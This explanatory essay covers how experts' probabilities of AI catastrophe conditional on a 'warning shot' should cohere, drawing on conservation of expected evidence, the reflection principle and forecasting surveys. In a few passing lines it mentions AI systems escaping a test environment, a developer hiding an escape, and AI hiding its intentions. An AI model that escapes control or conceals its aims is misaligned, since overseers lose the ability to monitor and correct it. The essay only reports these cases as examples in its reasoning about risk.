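Suppose that 30 of the expert's 60 futures without a warning shot have no powerful AI, and that powerful AI arrives without warning in the other 30, which include all 9 catastrophes. P(C|¬W) is then 15%. But an expert who takes "no warning shot" to mean "no powerful AI" will answer 0%, which makes the implied P(C) 10%. Another expert with the same 100 futures in mind, who takes it to mean "powerful AI arrives without warning", will answer 30%, which makes the implied P(C) 28%.

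It is reasonable to treat the absence of a warning shot as evidence that powerful AI was never built, but it is an error to treat this as certain. The inference may have a large effect on estimates. McCaslin and colleagues found that when superforecasters supposed that no *aligned* human-level AI would exist by 2070, their estimates of the probability of extinction fell on average, while those of experts concerned about AI risk rose. They suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the supposition to mean that human-level AI of any kind was less likely.

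### "If we do nothing"

When asked for an unconditional estimate, some people give the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything more to prevent it. McCaslin and colleagues tell interviewers in their interview guide not to accept this answer, and to ask for an estimate that takes everything into account, including whatever people will probably do about the risk.

Suppose people do nothing more in 20 of the expert's 100 futures, and 10 of those end in catastrophe. In the other 80 they act, and 9 end in catastrophe. An expert who estimates P(C) assuming people do nothing more will answer 50%. The conditional estimates of 25% and 15% already allow for the efforts people will probably make, so 50% is far above both, and no value of P(W) can make the answers coherent.

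This fault is especially misleading in a survey that doesn't ask for P(C|¬W). From a P(C) of 50%, a P(W) of 40% and a P(C|W) of 25%, a researcher would derive a P(C|¬W) of about 67%. The expert would seem to think that a warning shot greatly improves humanity's chances, but would have put P(C|¬W) at 15% if asked. Rosenberg and colleagues also derived the estimates for a "no" answer instead of asking for them.

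People can unintentionally leave part of society's response out of their estimates. In one study, a concerned participant lowered their estimate of AI catastrophe from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which they had largely ignored at first. If this participant had remembered regulation only when imagining a warning shot, their estimates with and without one could have disagreed by a few percentage points for that reason alone.

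### Learning of a warning shot and causing one

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Conditional Trees*, Will Aldred asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot, and whether they had considered that it could spur governments and the public to act. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that this warning shot, in which AI systems shut people out of ordinary life, might not provoke a useful response. It added that in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group gave a lower probability of catastrophe when asked to suppose that there had been escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage.

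P(C|W) should include both the evidence a warning shot gives that the technology is dangerous and the response to it. An expert who thinks only about the response is instead answering the question of what would happen if somebody *caused* a warning shot. Causing one might alarm governments, but it would not make the underlying technology more dangerous.

Suppose half of all possible worlds are dangerous, meaning that AI turns out to be hard to control. A warning shot has a 60% chance of occurring in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in any other. In both kinds of world, a warning shot makes people more careful and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a third, from 30% to 20% in dangerous worlds and from 3% to 2% elsewhere. In 1,000 futures, the catastrophes are:

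| | With a warning shot | Without a warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous worlds | 60 of 300 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Other worlds | 2 of 100 (2%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| All worlds | 62 of 400 (15.5%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |

Someone who learns that a warning shot will occur should put the chance of catastrophe at 15.5%, compared with 12% if they learn that none will. Learning of a warning shot raises the estimate, even though the shot reduces the risk in both kinds of world, because three quarters of warning shots happen in dangerous worlds. The average of the two figures, weighted by the 40% chance of a warning shot and the 60% chance of none, is 13.4%, which equals P(C).

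If somebody caused a warning shot in every world, half the worlds would still be dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe would be the average of 20% and 2%, which is 11%. If somebody prevented every warning shot, it would be the average of 30% and 3%, which is 16.5%. These two chances are commonly written P(C|do(W)) and P(C|do(¬W)), where "do" marks an event that somebody brings about. The average of the two chances, weighted by 40% and 60%, is 14.3%.

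That figure would be the chance of catastrophe if warning shots came at random, with a 40% chance in every world. It doesn't have to equal P(C). In the example, P(C) is lower because warning shots are more common in dangerous worlds, where they reduce the risk most.

An expert who gives both causal answers and a P(C) of 13.4% misses the check by less than a percentage point, which a researcher would probably attribute to rounding. But the answers are in the wrong order, with catastrophe less likely after a warning shot instead of more likely. Mixing the two kinds of answer is easier to detect. If the expert says 11% for causing a warning shot and 12% for learning that none will occur, the P(C) of 13.4% is higher than both. If the expert instead says 15.5% for learning that one will occur and 16.5% for preventing one, P(C) is lower than both. In either case, no value of P(W) would make the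 answers coherent, even though the expert's beliefs are coherent.

The same confusion occurs with prediction markets where traders bet on what will happen under some condition. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes a hypothetical market in which a boom in Crocs shoes is twice as likely if President Biden passes a certain law. The law might have no effect on sales, because Biden might pass it only after early signs of a boom. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* compares the problem to confounding in epidemiology, where a common cause makes two things occur together. In the warning-shot example, the common cause is how dangerous the world is.

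The causal question is still worth asking, particularly for someone deciding whether to stage an alarming public demonstration of what an AI system can do. In an online discussion, one forecaster gave a rough estimate of how often warning shots would turn a future otherwise headed for doom into a flourishing one. It multiplies four probabilities:

- 75% that at least one warning shot happens;
- 50% that people working on AI safety have a good plan for responding to it;
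- 35% that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out;
- 5% that the plan then makes the difference.

The product is about 0.66%. If the chance of doom without any warning shots were 20%, warning shots would lower it to about 19.87%. The product therefore can't be used as P(C|W) in the law of total probability. A person could accept this small reduction and still think catastrophe much more likely after a warning shot than without one, because warning shots are more common when AI is dangerous.

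In the example with 1,000 futures, warning shots reduce the number of catastrophes from 165 to 134, or by about 19%, which is far more than the forecaster estimates. The forecaster's figure is lower partly because it includes only responses planned by people working on AI safety, not what governments or the public might do on their own. It also leaves out warning shots that make matters worse. The 75% should be the chance of a warning shot in a future headed for catastrophe, which can differ from the overall chance. In the example, the chance is about 56% in those futures and 40% overall.

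### Wording the four questions

Some existing question formats prevent some of these contradictions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, offers "conditional pairs", which pose two conditional questions together. If the two conditions are the yes and no answers to one question, they cover every possible future. Rosenberg and colleagues put both deadlines in the same sentence, asking for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 given that an event happens by 2030.

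A survey can prevent the remaining faults by printing its definitions above all four questions. For example, a catastrophe could mean that AI causes the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. A warning shot could mean an incident before 2050 in which AI systems kill at least 1,000 people, at least a year before any catastrophe. The one-year gap is arbitrary, but it stops the catastrophe from counting as its own warning shot. The questions could then read:

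1. Allowing for everything you expect people, companies and governments to do about the risk, what is the probability of a catastrophe?
2. What is the probability of a warning shot, including one that only just meets the definition?
3. Suppose you learn that a warning shot will occur. Considering both what this tells you about AI and how people would respond, what is the probability of a catastrophe?
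4. Suppose you learn that no warning shot will occur. Powerful AI may or may not exist, smaller or later incidents may happen, and a catastrophe may come without warning. What is the probability of a catastrophe?

A researcher who also wants the causal estimate can ask what would happen if somebody caused a warning shot without changing how dangerous AI is, but should not include the answer in the sum.

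Longer questions have a cost, and McCaslin and colleagues' question writers had to consider how much effort each wording would demand of forecasters. A short test can show whether the extra words have worked. Before giving any numbers, the expert sorts a few imaginary futures into those with a warning shot and those without:

- AI causes human extinction in 2040 with no earlier incident;
- an AI system kills 5,000 people in 2051;
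- nobody builds powerful AI this century.

All three cases belong in the group without a warning shot. If the expert puts one in the other group, the researcher should clear up the misreading before checking whether the estimates are consistent. An expert who sorts all three correctly can still give inconsistent answers, through an error of judgment or a misreading that these cases don't test.

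## What an expected update after an incident implies today

The expert with the 100 futures puts the chance of catastrophe at 19% and would raise it to 25% after a warning shot. This prediction about a later opinion limits what the expert can believe today. If the expert became 95% sure of a warning shot and still expected to reach 25% after one, 19% would be too low, because the chance of a warning shot followed by a catastrophe would alone be 95% of 25%, or about 24%.

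This reasoning assumes that an expert who learns only that a warning shot has occurred will adopt today's P(C|W) as the new estimate, an assumption closely related to the reflection principle in philosophy. P(C|W) and P(C|¬W) are then the two estimates the expert might hold later.

### The two updates must balance

Since P(W) and P(¬W) add up to 1, P(C) equals P(W)P(C) + P(¬W)P(C). The law of total probability gives another expression for P(C). Setting the two equal and collecting the terms for each condition on its own side gives:

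P(W)[P(C|W) − P(C)] = P(¬W)[P(C) − P(C|¬W)]

The left side is the rise after a warning shot multiplied by the chance of one, and the right side is the fall without a warning shot multiplied by the chance of none. For this expert, 40% of a 6-point rise is 2.4 points, and 60% of a 4-point fall is also 2.4 points. The expected rise and fall cancel, so the average of the expert's possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, is today's 19%.

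In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) named the rule and derived it from the law of total probability. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers treated an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. A pessimist about AI would make the same mistake by treating an incident as evidence of danger and ten quiet years as evidence that AI systems are hiding their intentions. If an incident would raise the pessimist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, ten years without one must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

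The rise in the estimate if a warning shot occurs, divided by the fall if it doesn't, equals P(¬W)/P(W). For this expert, that ratio is 60/40, so the rise is one and a half times the fall. If an expert thinks a warning shot is only 1% likely, its occurrence must move the estimate 99 times as far as its absence.

An expert will learn much more than that a warning shot occurred, and P(C|W) is an average over those details. In the earlier example with weak and effective responses, the estimate rises to 50% after a weak response and falls to about 8% after an effective one. The average over all three possibilities is still 19%, with 8 points from the futures with a weak response, 2 from those with an effective one and 9 from those with no warning shot.

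### How much of the update to make now

It is tempting to say that anyone who expects an incident to make them much more worried should be much more worried already. Whether that is right depends on how likely they think the incident is. The earlier limit on P(C|W) also sets a minimum for today's estimate:

P(C) ≥ P(W)P(C|W)

Suppose an expert would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% after an incident. The second column of the table gives the lowest estimate the expert can coherently hold today. The third gives the exact estimate if the expert would put the chance at 5% without an incident.

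| Chance of the incident | Lowest coherent estimate today | Today's estimate if no incident means 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 27.5% |

The third column gives today's estimate, which rises from 5% to 30% in proportion to the chance of the incident. An expert who thinks the incident is 90% likely should already be nine tenths of the way to 30%, at 27.5%. An expert who thinks it is 10% likely should be only a tenth of the way, at 7.5%, and can coherently expect a large update if the incident happens.

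Now suppose an expert's estimate is 5% today, and the expert thinks the incident is 90% likely and expects the estimate to be 30% after it. The expert could make these numbers coherent by raising today's estimate to at least 27%, lowering the chance of the incident to one in six or less, or lowering the estimate expected after the incident to about 5.6% or less. The third option means accepting that the incident would barely raise the estimate.

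The same limit applies to incidents that have already happened. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, the kind of escape some people had been expecting. Someone who had thought it 90% likely could raise their estimate of catastrophe by at most a ninth after learning of it, for example from 9% to 10%. Someone who had thought it 5% likely could multiply their estimate by up to 20.

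If a warning shot would *lower* the estimate, the earlier check on survival sets a maximum for today's figure:

P(C) ≤ 1 − P(W)P(¬C|W)

Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 60%, but would lower it to 20% after a warning shot, believing it would frighten governments into a pause. If the pessimist thinks a warning shot is 90% likely, today's estimate can be at most 28%, even if catastrophe is certain without one. To stay at 60%, the pessimist can think a warning shot is at most 50% likely, and at exactly 50% must consider catastrophe certain without one.

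An expert can also be sure that a large update is coming without being able to make any of it in advance. If the expert with the 100 futures became certain of a warning shot but still didn't know how governments would respond, the estimate would be 25%. That would be the right figure until the response was known, even though the expert knew it would then move to 50% or to about 8%.

### Why an estimate can drift

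An average change of zero doesn't make a rise and a fall equally likely. In the bottom row of the table, the expert's estimate is 27.5%, with a 90% chance of rising by 2.5 points and a 10% chance of falling by 22.5 points. These changes average to zero, even though the expert can be fairly confident that the next one will be upward.

The rule requires only that the average change be zero, so a coherent forecaster can still predict the direction of an update. For example, a forecaster who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, can be 99% sure of an upward update. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the rule to test whether language models tend to move further towards their starting view as they reason. The paper correctly defines the rule in terms of expected values, but then says that reasoners "should never make predictable belief updates", which is too strong if taken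 literally.

When a question has a deadline, the likely direction of updates can stay the same for years. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance of a warning shot in the next ten years, with each year equally likely. The expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if there is a warning shot and 5% if there isn't. Suppose also that any catastrophe would come after the ten years, and that the date of the warning shot doesn't affect the risk. The expert's estimate today is therefore 10%.

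Of 100 such futures, 25 have a warning shot in the first five years, 25 have one in the next five, and 50 never have one. After five years without a warning shot, the expert can rule out the first 25. A warning shot is still to come in 25 of the remaining 75, so its probability is now one third. The estimate of catastrophe is therefore a third of 15% plus two thirds of 5%, or 8.3%.

| Years without a warning shot | Chance that one is still to come | Estimate of catastrophe |
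|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 17% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% |

In the first year, the estimate has a 95% chance of falling by about a quarter of a percentage point and a 5% chance of rising by five points. Starting at 5% would leave out the half of the futures in which a warning shot comes and the estimate jumps to 15%, so even ten falls in a row wouldn't show that the expert had been too slow to lower the estimate.

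### How likely a large rise can be

Conservation of expected evidence also means that a coherent person can give at most a 1/x chance to their estimate ever reaching x times today's value. For example, they can give at most a 50% chance to it ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to it ever growing tenfold.

The proof for a single later date is short. Suppose an expert puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% today, and let *a* be the chance that the expert's estimate will be 10% or higher in 2035. The average of the expert's possible 2035 estimates, weighted by their probability, has to be 1%. Estimates of 10% or higher contribute at least *a* times 10% to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so *a* is at most 1/10.

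But the estimate might reach 10% in 2030 and be back at 1% by 2035, and the argument so far would miss that. To include such cases, imagine that the expert keeps a written record alongside the estimate:

1. Each day the expert copies the current estimate into the record. The first time the estimate reaches 10% or more, the expert copies it once more and then never changes the record again.
2. While the expert is still copying, the record's average change from one day to the next is zero, by conservation of expected evidence. After that the record doesn't change at all. At any later date, the average of its possible values is therefore still 1%.
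3. In every future where the estimate has reached 10% by that date, the record stands at 10% or more, even if the estimate has since fallen. By the argument for a single date, those futures have a total probability of at most 1/10.
4. The limit is the same for every date, so it holds however long the expert continues.

If today's estimate is p, the same steps show that the chance of it ever reaching xp is at most p/(xp), or 1/x. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, proves the general theorem, Ville's inequality, in the same way, by stopping at the first crossing. Jean Ville published the theorem in 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting until he has won the casino's entire capital will probably fail. *The extended Ville's inequality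 for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) gives a version for investors, in which holding a fairly priced asset can't give anyone more than a 50% chance of doubling their money.

For a skeptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, the limits are:

| Estimate the skeptic might one day reach | Highest coherent chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% |
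| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

These limits apply to the combined chance of everything that might change the skeptic's mind, including warning shots, new arguments and appeals from worried scientists. If the skeptic sees a 2% chance that an incident will raise the estimate to 5%, that is already the whole limit, so they can't also expect some chance that a research paper will raise it to 5% if no incident occurs. Many skeptics would probably say that they'd take the risk seriously after a major incident. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can coherently say this only if they think such an incident is very unlikely, or if "seriously" means an estimate well below 5%.

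The limits are much looser for people who are already worried. A skeptic at 0.12%, the median among Rosenberg and colleagues' skeptics, can coherently assign at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's median of 20%. A concerned participant at 20% can coherently assign up to an 80% chance to one day falling to 0.12%, because their estimate of survival would only have to rise from 80% to 99.88%, a factor of about 1.25.

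Coherence also limits repeated swings in an estimate. An expert whose estimate is 10% has at most a 1/2 chance of reaching 20%. The chance of then returning to 10% is at most 8/9, because the probability of survival has to rise from 80% to 90%. The probability of five such rises, each followed by a fall back to 10%, is at most 1.7%. An expert who expects to go from 10% to 20% after each of the next five incidents, and to return to 10% each time, is therefore not coherent.

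A coherent person's estimate can rise tenfold up to one time in ten, so such a rise doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was incoherent. Even if a hundred skeptics' estimates all rise tenfold in the same week, the skeptics could still be coherent, since they may all have seen the same surprising event.

### "Just update all the way"

Some people's estimates of AI risk rise a little every year. Others in the online rationalist community sometimes tell them to move straight to where the trend is heading. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that this advice often misapplies conservation of expected evidence. Its example is someone who expects an AI catastrophe unless a researcher solves the problem of controlling AI, and who thinks a solution could come at any time. For that person, each year without a solution is slightly bad news, and a solution would be very good news.

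This is the reverse of the drift example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone finds a solution in the next ten years, with each year equally likely, and that the chance of catastrophe is 2% with a solution and 20% without one. The estimate starts at 11%, rises to 14% after five years without a solution and reaches 20% after ten. An expert who moved to 20% at the start would ignore the 50% chance that the estimate will fall to 2%.

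According to the post, the advice is sometimes right. An expert whose estimate is low because of one specific obstacle to dangerous AI should update fully when that obstacle is gone. A commenter gives a personal example about forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. The commenter's last "trip wire" was language models learning to do mathematics, which happened with Google's Minerva model.

A steadily rising estimate can also be a sign of updating too *fast*. Another commenter imagines someone who updates a little each time they hear another person announce that they now believe a claim. If all of these people rely on the same original evidence, the listener is counting it repeatedly. Extrapolating the trend would make the error worse, so the listener should instead undo some of the updates.

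The shape of the curve doesn't settle the matter, so it helps more to ask the expert which event would have reversed the trend and how likely it seemed at the time. In the example, the expert can answer that a solution had a 25% chance of arriving in the first five years and would have cut the estimate to 2%. A third commenter doubts that most people whose worry keeps rising have such a model, and without one they can't use this defence. A long record would also help. If an expert's estimates rose steadily on twenty unrelated questions, and each supposedly had an even chance of a sharp reversal, the probability of seeing none would be about one in a million.

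### Learning from dramatic events

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to shocking news, asking how much it matters whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone who finds two theories equally likely, one that gives a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic caused by a lab leak and one that gives 10%, for an average of 21.5%. If this person learns that a leak caused COVID-19, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence) raises the probability of the first theory from 50% to about 76% and the chance of such a pandemic in the next decade to about 27.5%. If they learn that there was no leak, the chance falls to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too.

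He extends the argument to the September 11 attacks. People could have studied past terrorism, concluded that an enormous attack would happen perhaps once in fifty years, and prepared for it. When it came, they would have had little reason to change their plans. He also describes how the effective altruism movement overcorrected. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, critics told the movement to denounce deceptive executives early and insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board failed to remove its chief executive, people drew almost the opposite lessons.

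Alexander's update is small because both theories he starts with treat lab leaks as fairly common. Suppose another reasoner gives a 10% chance to the theory that leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades, and a 90% chance to a theory that puts the figure at 0.1%. The average is 3.4%. After one such pandemic, it rises to about 32%, more than nine times as high. A warning shot could similarly raise the estimate of an expert who thinks AI systems are probably easy to control but gives some weight to the possibility that they are very dangerous.

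Alexander allows for this. His exceptions include events that someone had thought so unlikely that a single case calls for a large update, and events that expose a flaw in the person's model. He also thinks dramatic events matter a great deal for coordination. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse before the allegations against Harvey Weinstein, but the allegations showed everyone who wanted to act that others would join them. A warning shot could help in the same way even if it taught experts nothing new about AI, and an expert might then be right to lower their estimate of catastrophe. But if the expert had expected both the warning shot and the response, today's estimate should already include most of that reduction.

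William Briggs, a statistician, rejects Alexander's approach in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*. He argues that in 2019 most people had no clear idea of what a lab leak was, so they had no probability to update. He adds that what they later learned also changed the meaning of the hypothesis and the background evidence, and that treating it all as one data point leaves most of it out. The objection partly applies to warning shots, because an expert may learn more from details such as how an AI system escaped, or whether its developer hid the fact, than from the escape itself. But conservation of expected evidence still holds for a fixed definition of catastrophe, because the expert's estimate today should average over the details that might emerge. If the definition changes, the old and new estimates are about different things, so they don't have to satisfy the rule.

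Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010) suggest in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* that people overreact to a kind of disaster they had never experienced or considered, and underreact to a kind they know. For example, after a disaster they had never considered happens once, a rational person might raise their estimate of its chance from 0.01% to 1%, while a real person might raise it to 5%. Their evidence comes from house prices around St. Louis after the flood of 1993. Prices fell by 2–5% in areas where planners expected a flood once in 500 years, whether or not the water had reached them, but hardly changed in areas where planners expected one every 100 years, many of which had flooded.

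Prices in the 100-year areas could have held steady because buyers had already allowed for floods, as Alexander would recommend. Kousky and colleagues argue that buyers should still have updated. Local records went back only about two centuries, which is too short to measure a once-a-century risk precisely. The danger was also growing, and the 1993 flood was more severe than any before it. The record of AI incidents is much shorter, and the systems change every year, so an expert who has already seen several incidents may still have a lot to learn from the next.

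Kousky and colleagues disagree outright with Alexander about September 11. They argue that most Americans had never considered an attack on that scale, so their estimates should have risen a great deal. Much of the disagreement is about whose estimate to start from, since Alexander describes someone who had worked out the risk beforehand.

The first incident that people notice can also mislead them about how common such incidents are. *Inferences from alarming events* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1982) found that one tempting method can easily overstate a risk by a factor of three. Suppose the first AI accident to attract wide attention does $1 billion of damage after ten years of heavy AI use. Accidents of $1 billion or more are probably rarer than once a decade, though that rate seems natural to infer. The ten-year wait was for an accident of any noticeable size, and people would also have noticed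 one that did $200 million of damage.

To judge whether an update was the right size, an expert needs to know what they believed before the incident, and people remember this badly. Kousky and colleagues describe a survey of law students, published in 2003, in which about 40% said they had thought their personal risk from terrorism was higher before the September 11 attacks than they did when surveyed. In a 2005 study of business and professional students, more than two thirds said the same. An expert who wants to check an update against conservation of expected evidence therefore has to write down P(W), P(C|W) and P(C|¬W) before the incident.

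## Whether a predicted later opinion should count now

P(C|W) is an expert's judgment today, not a prediction of what they will say after a warning shot. An expert who knows how they react to bad news might put P(C|W) at 25% and still predict that they'll say 60% in the week after an incident.

The law of total probability uses only the first figure, so an expert's four answers can agree with one another and still disagree with the prediction. If they do, the expert has to decide whether the prediction is a reason to change today's estimate or to distrust the later one.

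### Before and after GPT-6

In 2023, when GPT-6 was still a distant prospect, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined someone who thinks it 80% likely that the model will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should therefore be 18%, which is 80% of 20% plus 20% of 10%. If they say 18%, they pass the check. (The event is an impressive model instead of an incident, but it plays the part of the warning shot.)

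But they chose the 20% while GPT-6 was only an idea. Faced with the real model, they will be much more frightened than they now imagine, and will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. If 50% is the right answer then, today's estimate should be 80% of 50% plus 20% of 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith compares this to young men setting off for a war, who might have agreed beforehand that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die, but hadn't taken it in.

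He also describes a bet that exploits the gap, assuming somebody could collect on it. Today the person agrees to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. The sale goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. They think the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so they are happy with the price. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

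A bookmaker who knows how the person will react can make the loss certain. The bookmaker buys the ticket from them on the same condition for $20, the price they now consider fair, and sells it back to them for $50 once they are frightened. The bookmaker also sells them a ticket for $24 today that pays $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart, which is a fair price if the chance of that is 80%.

| | Catastrophe ticket, sold and bought back | GPT-6 ticket | Total |
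|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is scary smart | −$30 | +$6 | −$24 |
| GPT-6 isn't scary smart | $0 | −$24 | −$24 |

The $24 loss matches the 24-point gap between 18% and 42%. The expert who said 12% in the earlier example also faced a certain loss, but that expert gave contradictory answers on a single day. Here the prices are consistent on each day, and the bookmaker profits from the change in prices between days.

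Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. If nearly all the risk comes from such systems, his estimate once they existed would have to be about 5/65, or 7.7%. He realized that he didn't expect to feel 92% safe once machines outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. If he expected his estimate to be 20% at that point, for example, his overall estimate should have been at least 13%. He more than doubled his overall estimate soon after releasing the report.

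He sides with the later reaction because his future self will have seen much more, and because people fully take in some things only up close. He calls this a judgment call.

### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should always side with their later selves. Write P₀ for a person's probabilities today and P₁ for the same person's probabilities at some later time. His reflection principle is:

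P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

If you suppose that you will later give A a probability of r, you should, on that supposition, give A a probability of r today. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. The person in the GPT-6 example breaks this rule because, on the supposition that they will be at 50%, they still think 20% is correct.

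Van Fraassen's argument is a Dutch book spread over time. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the general form of such arguments, which for reflection runs roughly as follows:

1. At any time, a person who gives A a probability of p should regard p dollars as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true.
2. Suppose a person thinks there is a chance d, greater than zero, that they will later give A a probability of r, but on that supposition gives A a different probability, n, today. A bookmaker can then combine bets at today's prices with a bet at the later price so that the person loses d × (r − n) whatever happens. If r is smaller than n, the bookmaker takes the opposite side of each bet.
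3. Anyone whose probabilities make such a set of bets look fair is incoherent.
4. So anyone who breaks the reflection principle is incoherent.

In the GPT-6 example, d is 80%, r is 50% and n is 20%, which gives the loss of 24 cents on the dollar.

Briggs accepts the arithmetic but rejects the third step. A person can suspect that they hold contradictory beliefs, such as that it is raining and that it isn't, without actually holding them, and may have good evidence for the suspicion. Briggs calls this suspicion self-doubt and argues that a bookmaker can exploit it too.

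Briggs tells the two apart by keeping the bets fixed and asking how they would turn out if the person's beliefs were different. The expert at 12% would lose on the same tickets whatever they believed. The person in the GPT-6 example loses because they will panic and buy back the ticket for $50. If they stayed calm, they would have no reason to buy it back, and if no catastrophe followed, they would keep the $20 and win $6 on GPT-6. The bets therefore show only that this person expects to react in a way they don't now endorse.

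Michael Rescorla also rejects the argument, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), where he argues that it depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, a person who breaks the reflection principle faces no certain loss if their probabilities are coherent and they update by conditionalization. Conditionalization means that a person who learns only W adopts today's P(C|W) as their new estimate. A person who updates by any other rule can still face a certain loss.

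### Later opinions that should not count

The best-known counterexample, from the philosopher David Christensen, is a hypothetical drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take it tomorrow should not be 99% sure today. Carlsmith's own exception is a person with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once aboard. The fear arises whether or not the plane is going to crash, so predicting it gives the person no evidence about the plane's safety.

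Forgetting causes a different problem. In an example by William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal, remembering only that you have spaghetti at 10% of dinners. Your later probability of having eaten spaghetti tonight will be 10%, even though you can now see that you are eating it. Similarly, an expert could read an inquiry's detailed finding that an AI system's escape was harmless, and in five years remember only that it escaped. Their later alarm would rest on less evidence than they have now.

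Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of the critics' cases resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgment. He also defended a more general version of the reflection principle without relying on Dutch books. But Beardman (2013) describes a consensus that reflection, as a rule about whose opinion to trust, does not apply to people whose reasoning is less than ideal.

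Briggs replaces the principle with a qualified one. People should obey reflection if they are certain that they will learn only truths and will update on them by conditionalization. For everyone else, Briggs derives a correction from the rules of probability:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the expected distortion, the average amount by which the later figure will exceed what true evidence supports. It is negative if the person expects to underreact.

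A case from Patrick Maher shows how the correction works. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he is guessing correctly, and a 5% chance that he is guessing wrongly. The correct probability of heads is therefore 95%, so you subtract five points from your later certainty.

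In other cases, whether the prediction should count depends on why the opinion would change. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects to become 90% sure that God exists if they study at a university where the professors think people may choose what to believe. Briggs says the prediction should count if the university would teach the agnostic to notice good evidence they now miss, should not count if it would only lower their standards, and should count in part if it would do some of each. Similarly, an expert might expect to be alarmed after an incident partly because all their colleagues will be alarmed. The colleagues might have noticed something important, or they might all be frightened by the same headline.

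In an example from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university seems to have made a great discovery, but knows that scientists in that position usually come to doubt their results within three months, with good reason. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects to learn only truths and to respond to them properly, the doubts should count today, before the contrary evidence arrives. The same reasoning can lower an estimate of AI risk. If an expert is alarmed by this week's incident but knows that investigators usually find such incidents less serious than they first appeared, the expert should already be less alarmed.

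### New reasoning without new evidence

Carlsmith's correction of his 5% estimate doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because he needed no new facts about AI. He worked out what his existing figures implied and found that he didn't believe it. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to evidence, and it assumes people already see what follows from their beliefs.

A person can still reasonably trust a conclusion before doing the reasoning behind it. Someone who learns that they will get 391 when they carefully multiply 17 by 23 should already believe that the answer is 391, because careful multiplication usually gives the right answer. An expert who expects a weekend of careful thought to raise their estimate should ask whether that thinking would be similarly reliable, or whether they expect to read only one side of an argument.

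A person's view of AI risk can change from day to day. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems to him like a long string of specific assumptions. Katja Grace, who also studies AI risk, suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once. If so, a gloomy estimate made after an incident may reflect only the evidence the person had in mind that day, and an average over several days would be a better guide than the gloomiest estimate.

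Some changes in a probability replace a careless guess rather than respond to new evidence. In an imaginary dialogue of Carlsmith's, someone is asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The second figure is ten billion times higher, but they haven't received any astonishing evidence. They never had a considered estimate. Similarly, an expert who gives 0.1% for a question they've barely thought about, and 2% an hour later, may have been replacing a guess. Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and not letting the old figure limit the new one.

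### Evidence that is hard to read

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that people can expect their opinions to move in a particular direction, on average, without being irrational now or later. His argument depends on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure what they should conclude from it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* sets out the argument and a reply to it.

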